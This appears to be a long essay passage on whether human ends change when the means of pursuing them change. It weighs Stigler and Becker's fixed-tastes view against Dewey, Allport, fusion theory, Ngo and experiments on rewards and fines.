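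Bayesian Investor's blog post *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) suggests a different constant, the value people place on their own empowerment. It proposes that the pursuit of wealth, prestige, dominance, safety and health largely comes from this value, and that most human values are subgoals. The post notes an exception for sex. Sexual desire evolved as a means of spreading genes, yet people often treat sex as an end. This exception may be large, since much of what people care about could have evolved because it was useful for something else. The reason a desire evolved is not the person's own reason for having it, and parents who love their children, for example, are not usually trying to spread their genes.

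A reader of Overcoming Bias goes further and argues that a rational person has only one basic value, the Good. On this view, someone who used to favour punishing homosexual acts and now favours tolerance has changed their mind about what promotes the Good. This view can accommodate any change in values, but it doesn't help predict what anyone will value next.

### Whether the theory excludes anything

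Another of Hanson's readers makes the same complaint about the whole approach. The reader argues that people who go on living apparently value their lives, but some later kill themselves, and asks what would count as a change in values if this doesn't. A defender could say that these people only ever valued life for what it contained, which may be true of some of them. But if defenders can always give such an answer, no observation can count against the theory.

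Stigler and Becker answer that their assumption is a rule for doing research. Without it, an economist can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes changed, and stop there. Under the rule, the economist has to name a price, income, skill or belief that changed, which others can then check. Changes in taste offer "endless degrees of freedom", in their words, while explanations by price have to fit the law that people buy less of something as its price rises. They acknowledge that the hypothesis can't be proved directly, and say economists should judge it by whether it gives more useful results than its rivals. They even call it trivial, since it merely amounts to applying standard economic logic as widely as possible.

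Assuming that ends stay fixed has produced good work. Researchers who do so look for the cost of an hour, or the years needed to recover an investment in skill, where they might otherwise have talked about national character or the stubbornness of old people. Raquel Fernández's model of married women's employment makes the same assumption and explains behavior by a change in belief, as women gradually learn what working would really cost them.

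However, a rule can be useful for research without being true. A detective who always looks for a financial motive may solve cases that others would give up on, but this doesn't show that every crime is about money. When Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, they are making a claim about the world, but their defence supports only the advice to keep looking for costs.

The rule is also less strict than it seems, because music capital is harder to check than a shop price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes the functions that turn goods into commodities as very difficult to determine. If an economist infers a listener's skill from how much they listen, then skill can explain any amount of listening. Given Adams and colleagues' result about virtual prices, a hidden cost that nobody measures separately is equivalent to a change of taste.

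Explanations by taste can also be tested against evidence. Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, notes that economists typically reject them because they "explain everything and therefore nothing", and replies that this is correct only if there is no evidence to constrain them. If a personality questionnaire such as Myers–Briggs measures what people care about before anyone looks at their choices, an explanation by taste can turn out wrong, just as an explanation by price can.

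Becker later extended the theory in *Accounting for Tastes* by making utility depend on stocks of personal and social capital, which reflect a person's past and the influence of other people. This further blurs the difference between the two sides, because a single fixed function of a person's activities and past can describe somebody who hates opera at 20 and lives for it at 50. Most people would say that this person's ends changed, even though the function stayed the same.

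### Situations nobody has met before

Ammann argues that minds like ours could not manage with fixed ends. Human cognitive resources are limited, so nobody starts life with a complete picture of what could happen. People eventually meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude to, and then they form one. They cannot have had that attitude all along, because their picture of the world did not contain the things it is about. Ammann concludes that they have acquired a new value. Her examples include contraception, space travel and artificial wombs. People do not yet have artificial wombs, but these could affect what they value about parenthood in ways that nobody can predict.

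If this argument works, it applies directly to changing means, because new technology is one of the main sources of unfamiliar situations. It is less relevant when a familiar means merely becomes cheaper.

The argument's weak point is the inference that if a situation is unfamiliar, people have no values that apply to it. A chess player can judge a position she has never seen because she cares about general features such as the safety of the king. Similarly, someone who cares about suffering has an attitude to a new anaesthetic as soon as they learn what it does. In Stigler and Becker's theory, most novelties are, like the anaesthetic, new ways to produce old commodities.

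Ammann replies that general values leave too much open. She imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child could grow up to be a pacifist, or could come to think that the state needs a monopoly on force to keep the peace. If both outcomes were possible, the child did not already implicitly hold either adult view. But the two adults might disagree only about what reduces violence, which is a difference in belief. The example works better if one of them refuses to commit violence even to prevent more of it, while the other accepts some violence for the sake of less overall. No fact about consequences settles that disagreement. If the child had no leaning either way, it acquired a new end whichever adult it became.

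Adding hidden values also creates a problem, Ammann says, because nobody can observe them or say in advance what they are. Stigler and Becker's music example, for instance, puts music appreciation in the utility function from the start, so a person who has never heard music already has a fixed taste for it. They could replace music appreciation with something broader, such as entertainment, and no longer need to suppose that people are born with a taste for symphonies or video games. But the theory would then no longer explain why someone fell in love with symphonies in particular. Any defender of fixed ends faces the same difficulty, because ends broad enough for a newborn to plausibly have predict very little.

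The defender can retreat to the more modest claim that some values are fundamental. Ammann distinguishes two meanings this could have. It could mean that some values are less likely to change than others, as the wish not to go hungry is less likely to change than a fondness for a certain dish. She agrees with that. Or it could mean that fundamental values never change and all other values are only strategies for satisfying them. She rejects this, partly because of how it affects conversation. If Garry's friend Harriet tells him what she finds marvellous in poetry, he may want to learn to love it too. If she tells him that poetry is an effective strategy for getting pleasure, he probably won't. That is a good reason not to describe values as strategies, but Harriet's love of poetry could still in fact be one.

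### Observations that would count against fixed ends

Stigler and Becker concede that it might count against their approach if behaviour stayed the same while prices and incomes changed. But they can explain many such cases, since it makes sense to ignore a small or temporary change, and new skills take time to learn. A fair test would therefore need a large, lasting change, and people who know about it and are young enough to adapt.

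The restored-costs test could provide other evidence. In the table, the experienced listener with an elasticity of 2 gets 8 units of enjoyment a week at £25 each. Suppose that tickets and recordings go up from £5 to £30 per hour of listening, while pay stays the same. A unit still takes 1 hour, so its full price returns to the £50 the beginner faced. If we ignore habit and the return on practice, fixed tastes imply that the listener goes back to 2 units a week. If they still get 5 a year later, music probably matters more to them than it used to.

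The test is meaningful only if the researcher measures the listener's skill beforehand, perhaps by how well they can follow an unfamiliar piece. Otherwise a defender could later claim that the listener now needs only half an hour for each unit, which would bring the full price back down to £25. The researcher also has to ask what the listener expects from music before the price goes up, so that nobody can invent a convenient belief later.

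Hanson's proposal can be tested in a similar way because it names an end. If people adopt values only to win respect, they should drop a value once it stops earning them respect, and should not act on it when nobody will find out. If someone has practiced a despised religion alone and in secret for decades, that is evidence against respect being the one constant end. A defender of fixed ends could then propose salvation instead, but would have to say what would make this person give up the religion.

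## Revising an end once its costs are known

Decades before Stigler and Becker declined to dispute about tastes, the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that tastes are "the one thing worth disputing about". Welchman's *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010) traces this remark to his view that people can reason about their ends as well as about how to reach them. Dewey set out that view most fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), where he argued that people judge an end largely by finding out what it takes to achieve it and what else it brings about. If he is right, learning about means is one of the ordinary ways ends change.

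### From a blocked path to an end-in-view

Dewey distinguishes prizing a thing, which is being drawn to it or holding it dear, from appraising it, which is judging it by what it takes to get and what it leads to. People usually act on habit without appraising anything, and start appraising when habit fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She stops, uneasy before she can say exactly what the problem is. Then she begins to want to get across. Dewey calls this a desire, which differs from an impulse because it includes an idea of an outcome. That outcome, as she pictures it while deliberating, is her end-in-view. It is vague at first, and she makes it more exact by looking around. She sees that she can't jump that far but could drag a log to the narrowest part.

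Now she examines the means. The log tapers, her balance is poor, and a fall could injure her badly. She also considers what would happen if she got across, and notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She then keeps, changes or drops her end. If she does cross, she finds out whether she likes the result, and that affects what she pursues next time. Dewey thinks it irrational to treat an end as fixed before making these enquiries.

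Dewey also thinks that people can appraise ends because every end is a means to something later. Welchman illustrates this with a mariner who sees a storm coming and has three ports to choose from. One is very safe but would delay the voyage and bring financial penalties. Another is less safe but quicker. The third is the home port, which would also bring penalties but would let the crew see their families. Reaching port is the mariner's immediate end, but it is also a means of staying afloat and continuing the voyage, which serves other ends in turn. Dewey calls this a continuum of means and ends.

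Dewey agrees that at any given moment a person holds some things dear without appraising them, which addresses the worry that appraisal never stops and so has nothing to give it direction. The person may appraise those same things on another occasion, much as Callard says that people assess one value while holding another fixed.

### Burning down houses to roast pigs

Dewey's best-known illustration comes from *Upon Roast Pig*, a comic essay of 1822 by the English writer Charles Lamb. Lamb claims to have learned from a Chinese manuscript that people ate their meat raw for seventy thousand ages. Then Bo-bo, a swineherd's son who liked playing with fire, burnt down the family's cottage with the pigs in it. He touched a pig, scorched his fingers, put them in his mouth and tasted crackling. From then on people burnt down a house whenever they wanted roast pork, until a sage realised that they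 could cook a pig without burning down a house.

Dewey argues that if ends had their value apart from the means, there would be nothing ridiculous about the villagers burning down houses to roast pork, since they got the pork they wanted. Their method looks absurd only when one compares the pork with the houses, and with less destructive ways of cooking. He adds that anyone with a memory would enjoy the pork a little less for thinking of the needless loss.

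But the story is just as consistent with ends that never change. The villagers want houses as well as pork, and it is foolish to burn down a house for a dinner when a grill would do. Stigler and Becker would say the same. Once the villagers have grills, they will presumably eat pork as happily as before, and more often. The story gives a good reason to consider the means before pursuing an end, but nobody in it comes to value roast pork less. Even the enjoyment that Dewey describes as spoiled would return once people could roast pork without burning down a house.

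### Nissen's criticisms

The philosopher Bruce Nissen argued in 1977 that Dewey had failed to break down the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. He objected that rejecting an end because the means are too demanding does not change the end's intrinsic value. The walker who turns back at the ditch may want to reach the lake as much as ever. She will cross if somebody builds a footbridge and the bear leaves, so by the restored-costs test her turning back was a price response.

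One possible reply comes from Dewey's later work, where he described prizing mainly in terms of behaviour. On that account, a person who stops pursuing something prizes it less. This makes his claim true only by definition, and it fails to distinguish the walker from someone who has lost all interest in lakes.

Dewey has a more interesting reply in "Educational Values", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). He says that science and poetry each contribute something distinct to a student's life, and that as intrinsic values they cannot be ranked. People rank them only when they have to choose, and then they judge each by what it would contribute to some further end. A starving man will put a meal above a concert, while a well-fed man who seldom hears music will do the opposite. If Dewey is right, there is no fixed quantity of intrinsic value that could stay the same when costs rise.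 Nissen's wording may suggest such a quantity, but his argument doesn't depend on one. The walker was disposed to cross if crossing was safe, and she still is. For the starving man, only the marginal value of a meal has risen, and he may still care about music as much as he did before.

Dewey's strongest reply is that people have not fully worked out how much each of their values matters before they face a decision. In his example, a man who has always cared more about durability and a low price than about style is buying a suit for job interviews. Dewey thinks that the man's old priorities cannot settle the choice, and that he has to decide afresh how much style matters for this suit.

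He may not have to. Suppose the stylish suit costs £300 more than the plain one, and raises his chance of getting a job that pays an extra £5,000 a year from 40% to 50%. On average, it brings him 0.1 × £5,000 = £500 in the first year, which is more than the extra £300. So if he cares only about money, he should buy the stylish suit. Style has become useful to him as a means to money, but his ends have not changed.

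But Dewey also claims that deliberating changes what the man prizes. Having looked closely at a lot of suits, he comes to like good tailoring more than he did. This certainly happens. If he still pays for a good cut years later, when there is nobody to impress, one of his ends has probably changed. But it changed because he paid attention to suits. Finding out that style was expensive would not have made him like good tailoring more, and might have made him like it less. So Nissen seems right that learning what an end costs, by itself, gives someone a reason to pursue it less but does not change how much they value it for its own sake.

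Nissen also thinks Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for achieving it, and the ditch example supports him. When the walker gives up jumping and looks for a log, she changes her plan, but her goal is still the lake. Dewey's *Means and Ends* (1938), a response to Leon Trotsky, does distinguish two senses of "end", the aim people have in view and the actual outcome. Stalin's defenders were then excusing the purges as necessary to preserve a socialist regime, and Dewey wanted people who make such claims to examine everything their methods bring about. That is sound advice, but distinguishing aims from outcomes doesn't answer Nissen's objection that Dewey confuses aims with plans.

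Dewey can partly answer the objection about symmetry. Nissen says that the relation between means and ends is not symmetrical, and plainly the mariner makes for port for the sake of safety, not the other way round. Dewey can accept this and still say that information travels both ways. The mariner uses his aim to decide which routes to look into, and what he learns about them helps him settle on an aim. The idea that every end is also a means is harder to defend. Everything has consequences, but people don't always want things for that reason. For example, a dying woman who asks to hear a favourite quartet once more is not using it as a means to something else.

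The remaining objection is that some means form no part of their end. The bus ride to a concert, unlike the notes, is not part of the music. Dewey can agree, since in *Art as Experience* (1934) he contrasts means that become part of the result with external ones, such as a journey that the traveller would gladly skip.

When a hill gets a cable car, someone who wants the view has an easier way to get it, and their end stays the same. For someone who wants to climb the hill, the cable car is not a means at all. If everyone else takes it and the path becomes overgrown, the climber loses something that an easier way to the view can't replace. Dewey's claim that the means help to make the end what it is holds for the climber but not for the sightseer. We should therefore ask whether the old way of doing things was part of what people wanted before deciding whether a new machine has changed their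 ends.

### Choosing a career

Ines, a hypothetical 24-year-old laboratory assistant whose contract is about to end, has always wanted to help sick people. Her first idea is to become a surgeon. Following Dewey's procedure, she looks into what this takes and finds that she would need more than ten years of training, with several moves to other cities and a lot of night work. She also learns that surgeons often see a patient only a few times. She gives up the idea and decides to train as a community nurse in her home town.

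As with the walker, we can't tell from the decision alone whether an end changed. Suppose a nearby hospital offers a surgical course that takes only three years. If Ines accepts, the length of the training had put her off. If she declines because she wants to know her patients, either she has come to care more about that, or she always cared this much and has only now learned what surgery is like. Dewey's account describes her enquiries well, but it doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

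#### Making a vague end specific

Henry Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, says that Dewey struggled for most of his career with the role of final ends, meaning things that people pursue for their own sake, and never satisfactorily resolved it. Part of the trouble is that reasoning in context is compatible with very general ends. Richardson points out that someone who believes in essential human goods could accept Dewey's ends-in-view and regard each as a version of one of those goods, adapted to the circumstances.

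Richardson's own theory, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), starts from this relation between a general end and a more specific one. One end specifies another if anything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one, and the new end adds relevant detail, such as how, where, when or for whom. "Keep fit by swimming" specifies "keep fit", while "look fit" does not. People have reason to adopt a specification if it makes their ends cohere, so that they support and make sense of one another. They do not need a common scale for weighing ends against one another.

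Ines also wants to stay close to her father, who is getting frail. That didn't conflict with helping the sick while she worked in the laboratory, but ten years of moving around would end her weekly visits to him. On Richardson's account, she can ask what she cares about in helping sick people and make the end more specific. She arrives at "help sick people whom I get to know over the years, in the town where I live". Every way of doing that is a way of helping sick people, and she can do it while still visiting her father.

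Here, by contrast, the costs bring two of her ends into conflict, and she responds by making one of them more specific. If she now cares about this more specific end for its own sake, the three-year surgical course will no longer tempt her, even though it removes the cost that made her reconsider. Ammann calls this kind of change refinement, and the restored-costs test would detect it.

However, many different sets of ends can be coherent. Ines's ends would also have been coherent if she had specified the one concerning her father as "telephone him every evening and spend the holidays with him" and become a surgeon. This is a weakness for anyone who wants reasoning to deliver a single answer. But it also makes it harder to say that she merely discovered what she had wanted all along, since her earlier ends fitted both lives. A more serious worry is that she might choose whichever specification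 is convenient and then persuade herself that it captures what mattered to her. Richardson can say that a good specification has to make sense of why the old end mattered to her, but it may be hard for others, and perhaps for Ines herself, to tell a good specification from a convenient one.

#### Finding something to live for

Richardson's Ines already has an end to work on. In his article *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz considers how someone might rationally acquire a final end. His answer is that some ends, which he calls maieutic (from the Greek word for midwifery), consist in coming to have other ends. Settling on a career is an example, because a person achieves it only by coming to want a particular career. Finding something to live for is a broader example.

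Suppose Ines has never much wanted to help the sick or do anything else, and this bothers her. She tries a few placements. Nursing is open to her, she turns out to be good at it, and she can imagine it absorbing her for decades, so she takes it up to have something to live for. A few years later, she cares about her patients for their own sake.

Choosing something as a means and then holding it as an end sounds contradictory. Schmidtz resolves this by separating the reason for adopting an end from the reasons one has while pursuing it. When Ines sits up with a frightened patient, she does it for the patient. If she did it to give her life a purpose, it would probably give her less of one. She also cannot simply decide to care. She can only put herself in situations where caring may develop, a process that Callard's theory of aspiration addresses.

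Of the three accounts, this one matters most to the question of changing means, because it implies that a temporary difference in how hard ends are to pursue could have a lasting effect on what someone values for its own sake. Ines is more likely to try careers that are easy to enter, which influences the ends she adopts. Once she has adopted an end, she may keep it even after the alternatives become easier. If surgical training became short and free ten years later, she might well stay in nursing, because leaving would by then be a loss to her.

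A defender of fixed ends can reply that Ines had one constant end throughout, to find something to live for. In a sense this is true, and Schmidtz's theory depends on it. But as Ammann says of other very broad ends, it doesn't help anyone predict what Ines will care about. By Kubala's sign, nursing is also more than a means for her, since she would feel a loss if she exchanged her patients for a different purpose in life that worked equally well.

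Schmidtz's and Richardson's accounts are good evidence that revising an end in this way can be reasonable, but much weaker evidence that it is common, since neither claims to have measured how often people do it.

### Technology and the right to be forgotten

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina apply Dewey's ideas to whole societies. They think of values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A new technology can leave people feeling that something is wrong before they can say what. They start to enquire, try out their existing values and sometimes find them inadequate. Often they only reinterpret a value for that case. If many people do this in many cases, the general understanding of the value may shift. More rarely, a new value emerges, and van de Poel and Kudina give sustainability as an example.

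Van de Poel and Kudina discuss the right to be forgotten as one case. The early internet encouraged people to keep everything forever, which seemed an advantage until old material began to harm them. A teacher could lose a job over an old photograph with bottles of alcohol in it. A conviction could be the first thing an employer saw in a search, long after the person had served the sentence. People objected, first individually and then in court, and in 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that individuals can ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as a shift in the general understanding of a value, though they accept that one could see it as a milder change.

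There is a good case for the milder reading. Being forgotten used to be easy, because newspapers went into archives that hardly anyone visited and people could move to another town. People started asking for it when search engines made it hard. As van de Poel and Kudina note, a 1974 British law allowed some convictions to be ignored after a period of rehabilitation, so at least some people cared about this well before the web. Since a value in their sense is a shared standard, a society can acquire a new one without any of its members changing what they value for its own sake.

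Their account also leaves open whether such a shift is an improvement. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel treats descriptions of how values change as largely independent of theories about whether moral values themselves can change.

We would know more about why people want to be forgotten if search results faded after a few years, making it about as easy as it was in 1980. If people then lost interest in the right to be forgotten, scarcity probably explains most of the demand. If they went on to object to paper archives that nobody had minded before the web, they would seem to care more about being forgotten than they once did.

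## How a means comes to be valued for itself

Ines took up nursing to have something to live for, and after a few years she cared about her patients for their own sake. Several writers have thought that something similar happens to people who aren't looking for a new end. After using a means for long enough, they start to want it for itself, and they go on wanting it when it is no longer useful. If this is common, new means regularly produce new ends after a delay.

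### Mill on money and virtue

In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defends the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Misers and virtuous people look like counterexamples, because Mill accepts that misers desire money for its own sake and that virtuous people desire virtue in the same way. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people associate it with the things it buys and so come to desire it for itself. The desire to own money can keep growing even as the desires it could satisfy fade. Mill thinks people come to love virtue through the same process.

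Mill keeps happiness as the only end by saying that money and virtue have become parts of happiness for people who value them for themselves. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore calls this a "naked and glaring contradiction" of Mill's view that people desire only pleasure. He has a point, since Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. This is a problem for Mill's hedonism, but his observation that misers come to value money for itself could be correct even if happiness is only one end among several.

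Someone who thinks people's ends are fixed would say that the miser has always wanted security and hoards in case of disaster. One could test this by offering him a reliable lifetime income, enough to cover any emergency, in exchange for the hoard. If he accepts without a sense of loss, money was only his means to security. If he refuses even though he believes the income is reliable, Mill seems right that the miser has come to value money for itself.

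### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport generalized from cases like the miser's. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer draws nourishment from its seed. He was opposing psychologists who traced every motive to a few inborn instincts. William McDougall, for example, thought that a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care all drew their energy from the parental instinct. Stigler and Becker's commodities play a similar part in economics to these instincts. Allport thought that people's goals were too varied to be explained by a few shared instincts, and he found it suspicious that instinct theorists gave different lists of them.

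Allport held that a motive that has become autonomous survives the loss of the end it once served. His examples include a man who went to sea to earn a living, is now a rich banker, and still craves the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work earns no praise and costs him money. A mother who never wanted her son looks after him at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps hopes for support in old age. She comes to love him, and she still stands by him years later, when he is a criminal who drains her savings and none of her original reasons remain.

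Allport offers these as familiar types, not as people he had studied, and several of them could be explained without any change in what the person valued for itself. The sailor, for example, may always have liked danger and open space and only discovered this at sea. The mother is harder to explain this way, because she had strong reasons to give up on her son and none of her original reasons for caring for him remained.

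He also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a task while hungry often went on performing it when full, and others kept to a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears. A month after the start, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, though a microscope showed no irritation. These results are much weaker evidence than the human examples because they look like habits, and habit is the main reason the restored-costs test can mislead. Allport's report that factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace when it ended is weak for the same reason. The banker's longing is stronger evidence because he misses the sea after years away from it, when he has no habit to keep up.

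McDougall had an objection to theories of this kind. If using a means turned it into an end, then walking and getting dressed, which people do every day of their lives, ought to be passions by now. Allport conceded a lot to this. He concluded that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. A learner driver is eager to master driving, but once the skill is automatic it serves only to get to places. Art, science, religion and love keep their hold because nobody ever perfects them. (He allowed that some people do like walking or talking for its own sake.)

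Allport's account implies that if a new tool makes it easy to do a craft perfectly, people will lose interest in the craft itself and want only its products. It also implies that many means never become ends, however long people use them.

Allport's list is broad enough to include phobias, tics and the prisoner who comes to love his shackles. The prisoner's love seems closer to an adaptive preference, since he can't have anything else. A person with a phobia of trains does not value avoiding trains for its own sake and would usually be delighted to lose the fear. So a motive can outlive its origin without being an intrinsic value, and it helps to ask whether the person would want to be rid of it.

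### Means-ends fusion

A more recent theory gives conditions under which people should start to treat a means as an end. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people are intrinsically motivated to do something to the degree that they experience the activity and its goal as one thing. They call this means-ends fusion. Someone strolling in a park would find it odd to be asked what the stroll is for. Someone crossing the same park to get to work has an answer ready, and keeps an eye on the time. Kruglanski and colleagues think that fusion becomes stronger when

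- the person has repeatedly reached the goal through the activity,
- the activity serves only that goal, and nothing else serves it,
- the activity and the goal resemble each other, and
- the goal follows soon after the activity.

Woolley and Fishbach tested the last condition in *It's about time* (2018). In one experiment, they asked some people to think about what they gained while watching a late-night news show, such as learning something, and others to think about later benefits, such as having something to talk about. The first group was more intrinsically motivated to watch. In further experiments, people who expected an immediate bonus were more motivated than people who would get it later or not at all. Their review of this research, *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, reports that participants who were paid immediately for reading a book excerpt enjoyed it more than those who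 had to wait a month for payment, and were more likely to go on reading in their free time.

In one related experiment described in the review, gym-goers told to pick the weight-lifting exercise they most enjoyed did about 50% more repetitions than those told to pick the most effective one, though the exercises were similarly difficult. In another, people chose between two identical bags of baby carrots. Those told to choose the tastier-looking carrots ate almost 50% more than those told to choose the healthier-looking ones.

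These experiments show that the timing of a reward affects how an activity feels, but they don't show a change in intrinsic value. Someone who eats more carrots after a researcher mentions taste has probably not come to care more about carrots. Psychologists measure intrinsic motivation by how much people enjoy an activity and whether they continue when free to stop. A person can enjoy something for an afternoon without valuing it in the fuller sense that Callard and Scheffler describe, which includes being vulnerable to feeling its loss. Enjoying it regularly for a year, though, might well change what that person values.

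Fusion theory and functional autonomy seem to disagree about what happens when the original end disappears. In fusion, the activity gets its appeal from the goal. According to a summary in *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees’ intrinsic motivation* (2025), the goal has to be active for this to happen. If so, Allport's sailor should gradually stop missing the sea once he no longer needs to earn a living there, unless he has come to associate it with another goal he still has.

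The evidence is mixed on whether people stay interested in an activity after losing one of their reasons for doing it. Fishbach and Woolley report that Higgins and colleagues (1995) gave children a booklet to read and colour, which they liked. The children became less interested in reading when the researchers took away the colouring, and less interested in colouring when they took away the reading. But Fishbach and Woolley also cite Acland and Levy's (2015) finding that paying people to exercise can increase exercise even after the payments stop. They suggest that people may have come to enjoy it. Exercise also makes people fitter, though, so they could equally be exercising more because each session is easier. Neither result settles what happens over longer periods, such as the years a sailor spends at sea before he retires to a bank.

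### Ngo's comparison with genes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that strategies become goals so routinely that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He imagines someone trying to sort genes into the same two categories. Instrumental genes would build traits that help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the payload that the others exist to pass on. This person might decide that a plant's payload is its chlorophyll genes, since these hardly ever change. The theory would make correct predictions, because other plant genes tend to evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes. But evolution doesn't favour chlorophyll for its own sake. The chlorophyll genes evolved early, many later genes evolved to fit them, and they are now hard to replace without breaking everything that depends on them.

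Ngo thinks human values grow in much the same way. Children start with a few vague values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become harder to change, and people develop further strategies to carry them out. We could therefore describe someone's goals by which ones have power over others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal. On this view, acquiring skills and resources is also a way of acquiring values.

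The comparison suggests that a hardened strategy will survive the loss of its original purpose if enough other things depend on it. Suppose a man moves to a city for a job, then marries there and joins a choir. If the job ends, he will probably stay. But he may be staying only for his wife and the choir, and might leave without regret if they moved. So dependence explains why a means is hard to replace, but not why anyone would value it for its own sake.

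One objection from Ngo's readers is that his theory makes false predictions. Many people work at a job for decades and never grow to love it, while others love something the first time they try it, even though they had no particular purpose in trying it. Ngo can partly explain love at first try, since he accepts that people start with some values that were never strategies, and a new experience may satisfy one of those. The unloved job is a bigger problem for his theory. Fusion theory explains it better, because wages usually arrive well after the work, and a person could earn them in many other ways. A theory on which strategies become values simply with time can't offer that explanation.

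Another reader defended the old distinction by arguing that instrumental goals depend on beliefs, as in Yudkowsky's penicillin example. Someone who eats spinach only for their health has a reason to stop if they learn it isn't healthy. But someone who likes the taste of chocolate may still want it even if they know it is bad for them. An instrumental goal can therefore be mistaken because it depends on a false belief, in a way that a terminal goal cannot.

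This is a good reply to the claim that there is no distinction, but it doesn't show that strategies never harden into values. After eating spinach for 20 years, a person might keep eating and enjoying it even after reading that it does them no good. Similarly, the mother in Allport's example hoped for support in old age and stood by her son even after that hope proved wrong. The belief test can show how far a strategy has hardened in a particular person.

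Ngo also compares new goals to new employees. A company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and he assumes that a person cannot adopt a goal without making it terminal in some sense. The spinach eater who stops at once seems to be a counterexample. A critic of Ngo also pointed out that people can often work out directly what a goal requires, in which case it is unclear why they need new goals at all. (Another accepted that values often grow this way, but asked whether a company's founders, if they could cheaply prevent their original aims from drifting, shouldn't do so.)

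### Rewards that weaken a motive

A new external incentive can have the opposite effect and make people less interested in something they used to do for its own sake. In the classic experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised some children a "Good Player Award", with a gold star and a red ribbon, for drawing. They gave others the same award as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and offered no award. The children who had drawn for a promised award spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17–18% in the other two groups. Since the surprise award didn't reduce children's interest, the reduction must have come from drawing with the award in mind.

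Lepper, Greene and Nisbett thought the children had inferred from their own behaviour that they drew to get awards. Fishbach and Woolley think instead that the award weakened the association between drawing and its original goal, self-expression. They mention similar results with food. When researchers told children aged three to five that carrots or crackers would help them read or count, they ate less of them. A college cafeteria served almost 30% less of a turnip dish when its label mentioned health than when it mentioned herbs and honey.

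Some of these may be changes in belief. A child who hears that crackers are useful may suspect that they taste bad. Fishbach and Woolley report that online workers made this kind of inference, expecting to enjoy a task less when they heard it would pay more. But the workers who received the bonus enjoyed the task more.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewards for taking part in a task lowered the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person showed less interest than about 66% of unrewarded people. Praise raised that time by 0.33. Reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 after rewards for taking part and 0.17 after rewards for completing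 the task. This is a reason for caution, because we would expect people who had come to care less about the task to say so.

The meta-analysis was part of a dispute with Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron, who had argued in 1996 that rewards do harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Deci and his colleagues objected that the earlier meta-analysis behind this claim had mixed in dull tasks, which people already had little intrinsic motivation to do. Both sides could agree that promising a prize for an enjoyable activity often makes people do it less afterwards, and that praise usually doesn't. They disagreed mostly about how much this should worry teachers and employers.

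Fishbach and Woolley are closer to Eisenberger and Cameron on paid work. Employees expect to be paid, so wages rarely weaken their interest, and withholding expected pay can weaken it. Hossain and Li (2014) found that a small payment reduced interest in a task when they described it as a favour, but not when they called it additional work or paid more. A study of West Point cadets, however, found that those who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than those with only the first aim. But nobody assigned the cadets their motives, so the career-minded ones may have differed in other ways.

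The harm may also be brief. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Goswami gave people 8 choices before a reward was available, 10 while it was available and 12 afterwards. This design can track changes from one choice to the next, whereas most earlier experiments measured interest only once. Fishbach and Woolley report that Goswami and Urminsky (2017) found only a short drop in effort, as if people felt they had earned a rest, and then a quick recovery. Needing a rest doesn't mean that someone's ends have changed. But it can't fully explain the nursery-school result, because those children had at least a week to recover.

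### The day-care fine

Fines are external incentives too, and the best-known example comes from Israeli day-care centres. Parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested whether a fine would help. An earlier version of *A fine is a price* describes 20 weeks of observation. For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. They then introduced a small fine, for arriving at least 10 minutes late, at some of the centres and left the others as a control group. The number of late parents at the fined centres rose sharply and stayed high. At the start of week 17 the researchers removed the fine, and during the last four weeks lateness stayed at the same high level. (The earlier version gives 7 fined centres out of 11, while the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of *A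 Fine Is A Price* gives 6 out of 10 for the published study.)

Many readers take this as evidence that the fine changed what parents cared about. On this reading, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine made the extra time look like a service they could buy, and the old feeling did not come back when the service became free. The economist Samuel Bowles discusses such effects as part of a larger argument that institutions shape preferences. The restored-costs test also suggests a value change, since parents did not return to their old behaviour when the old price was restored.

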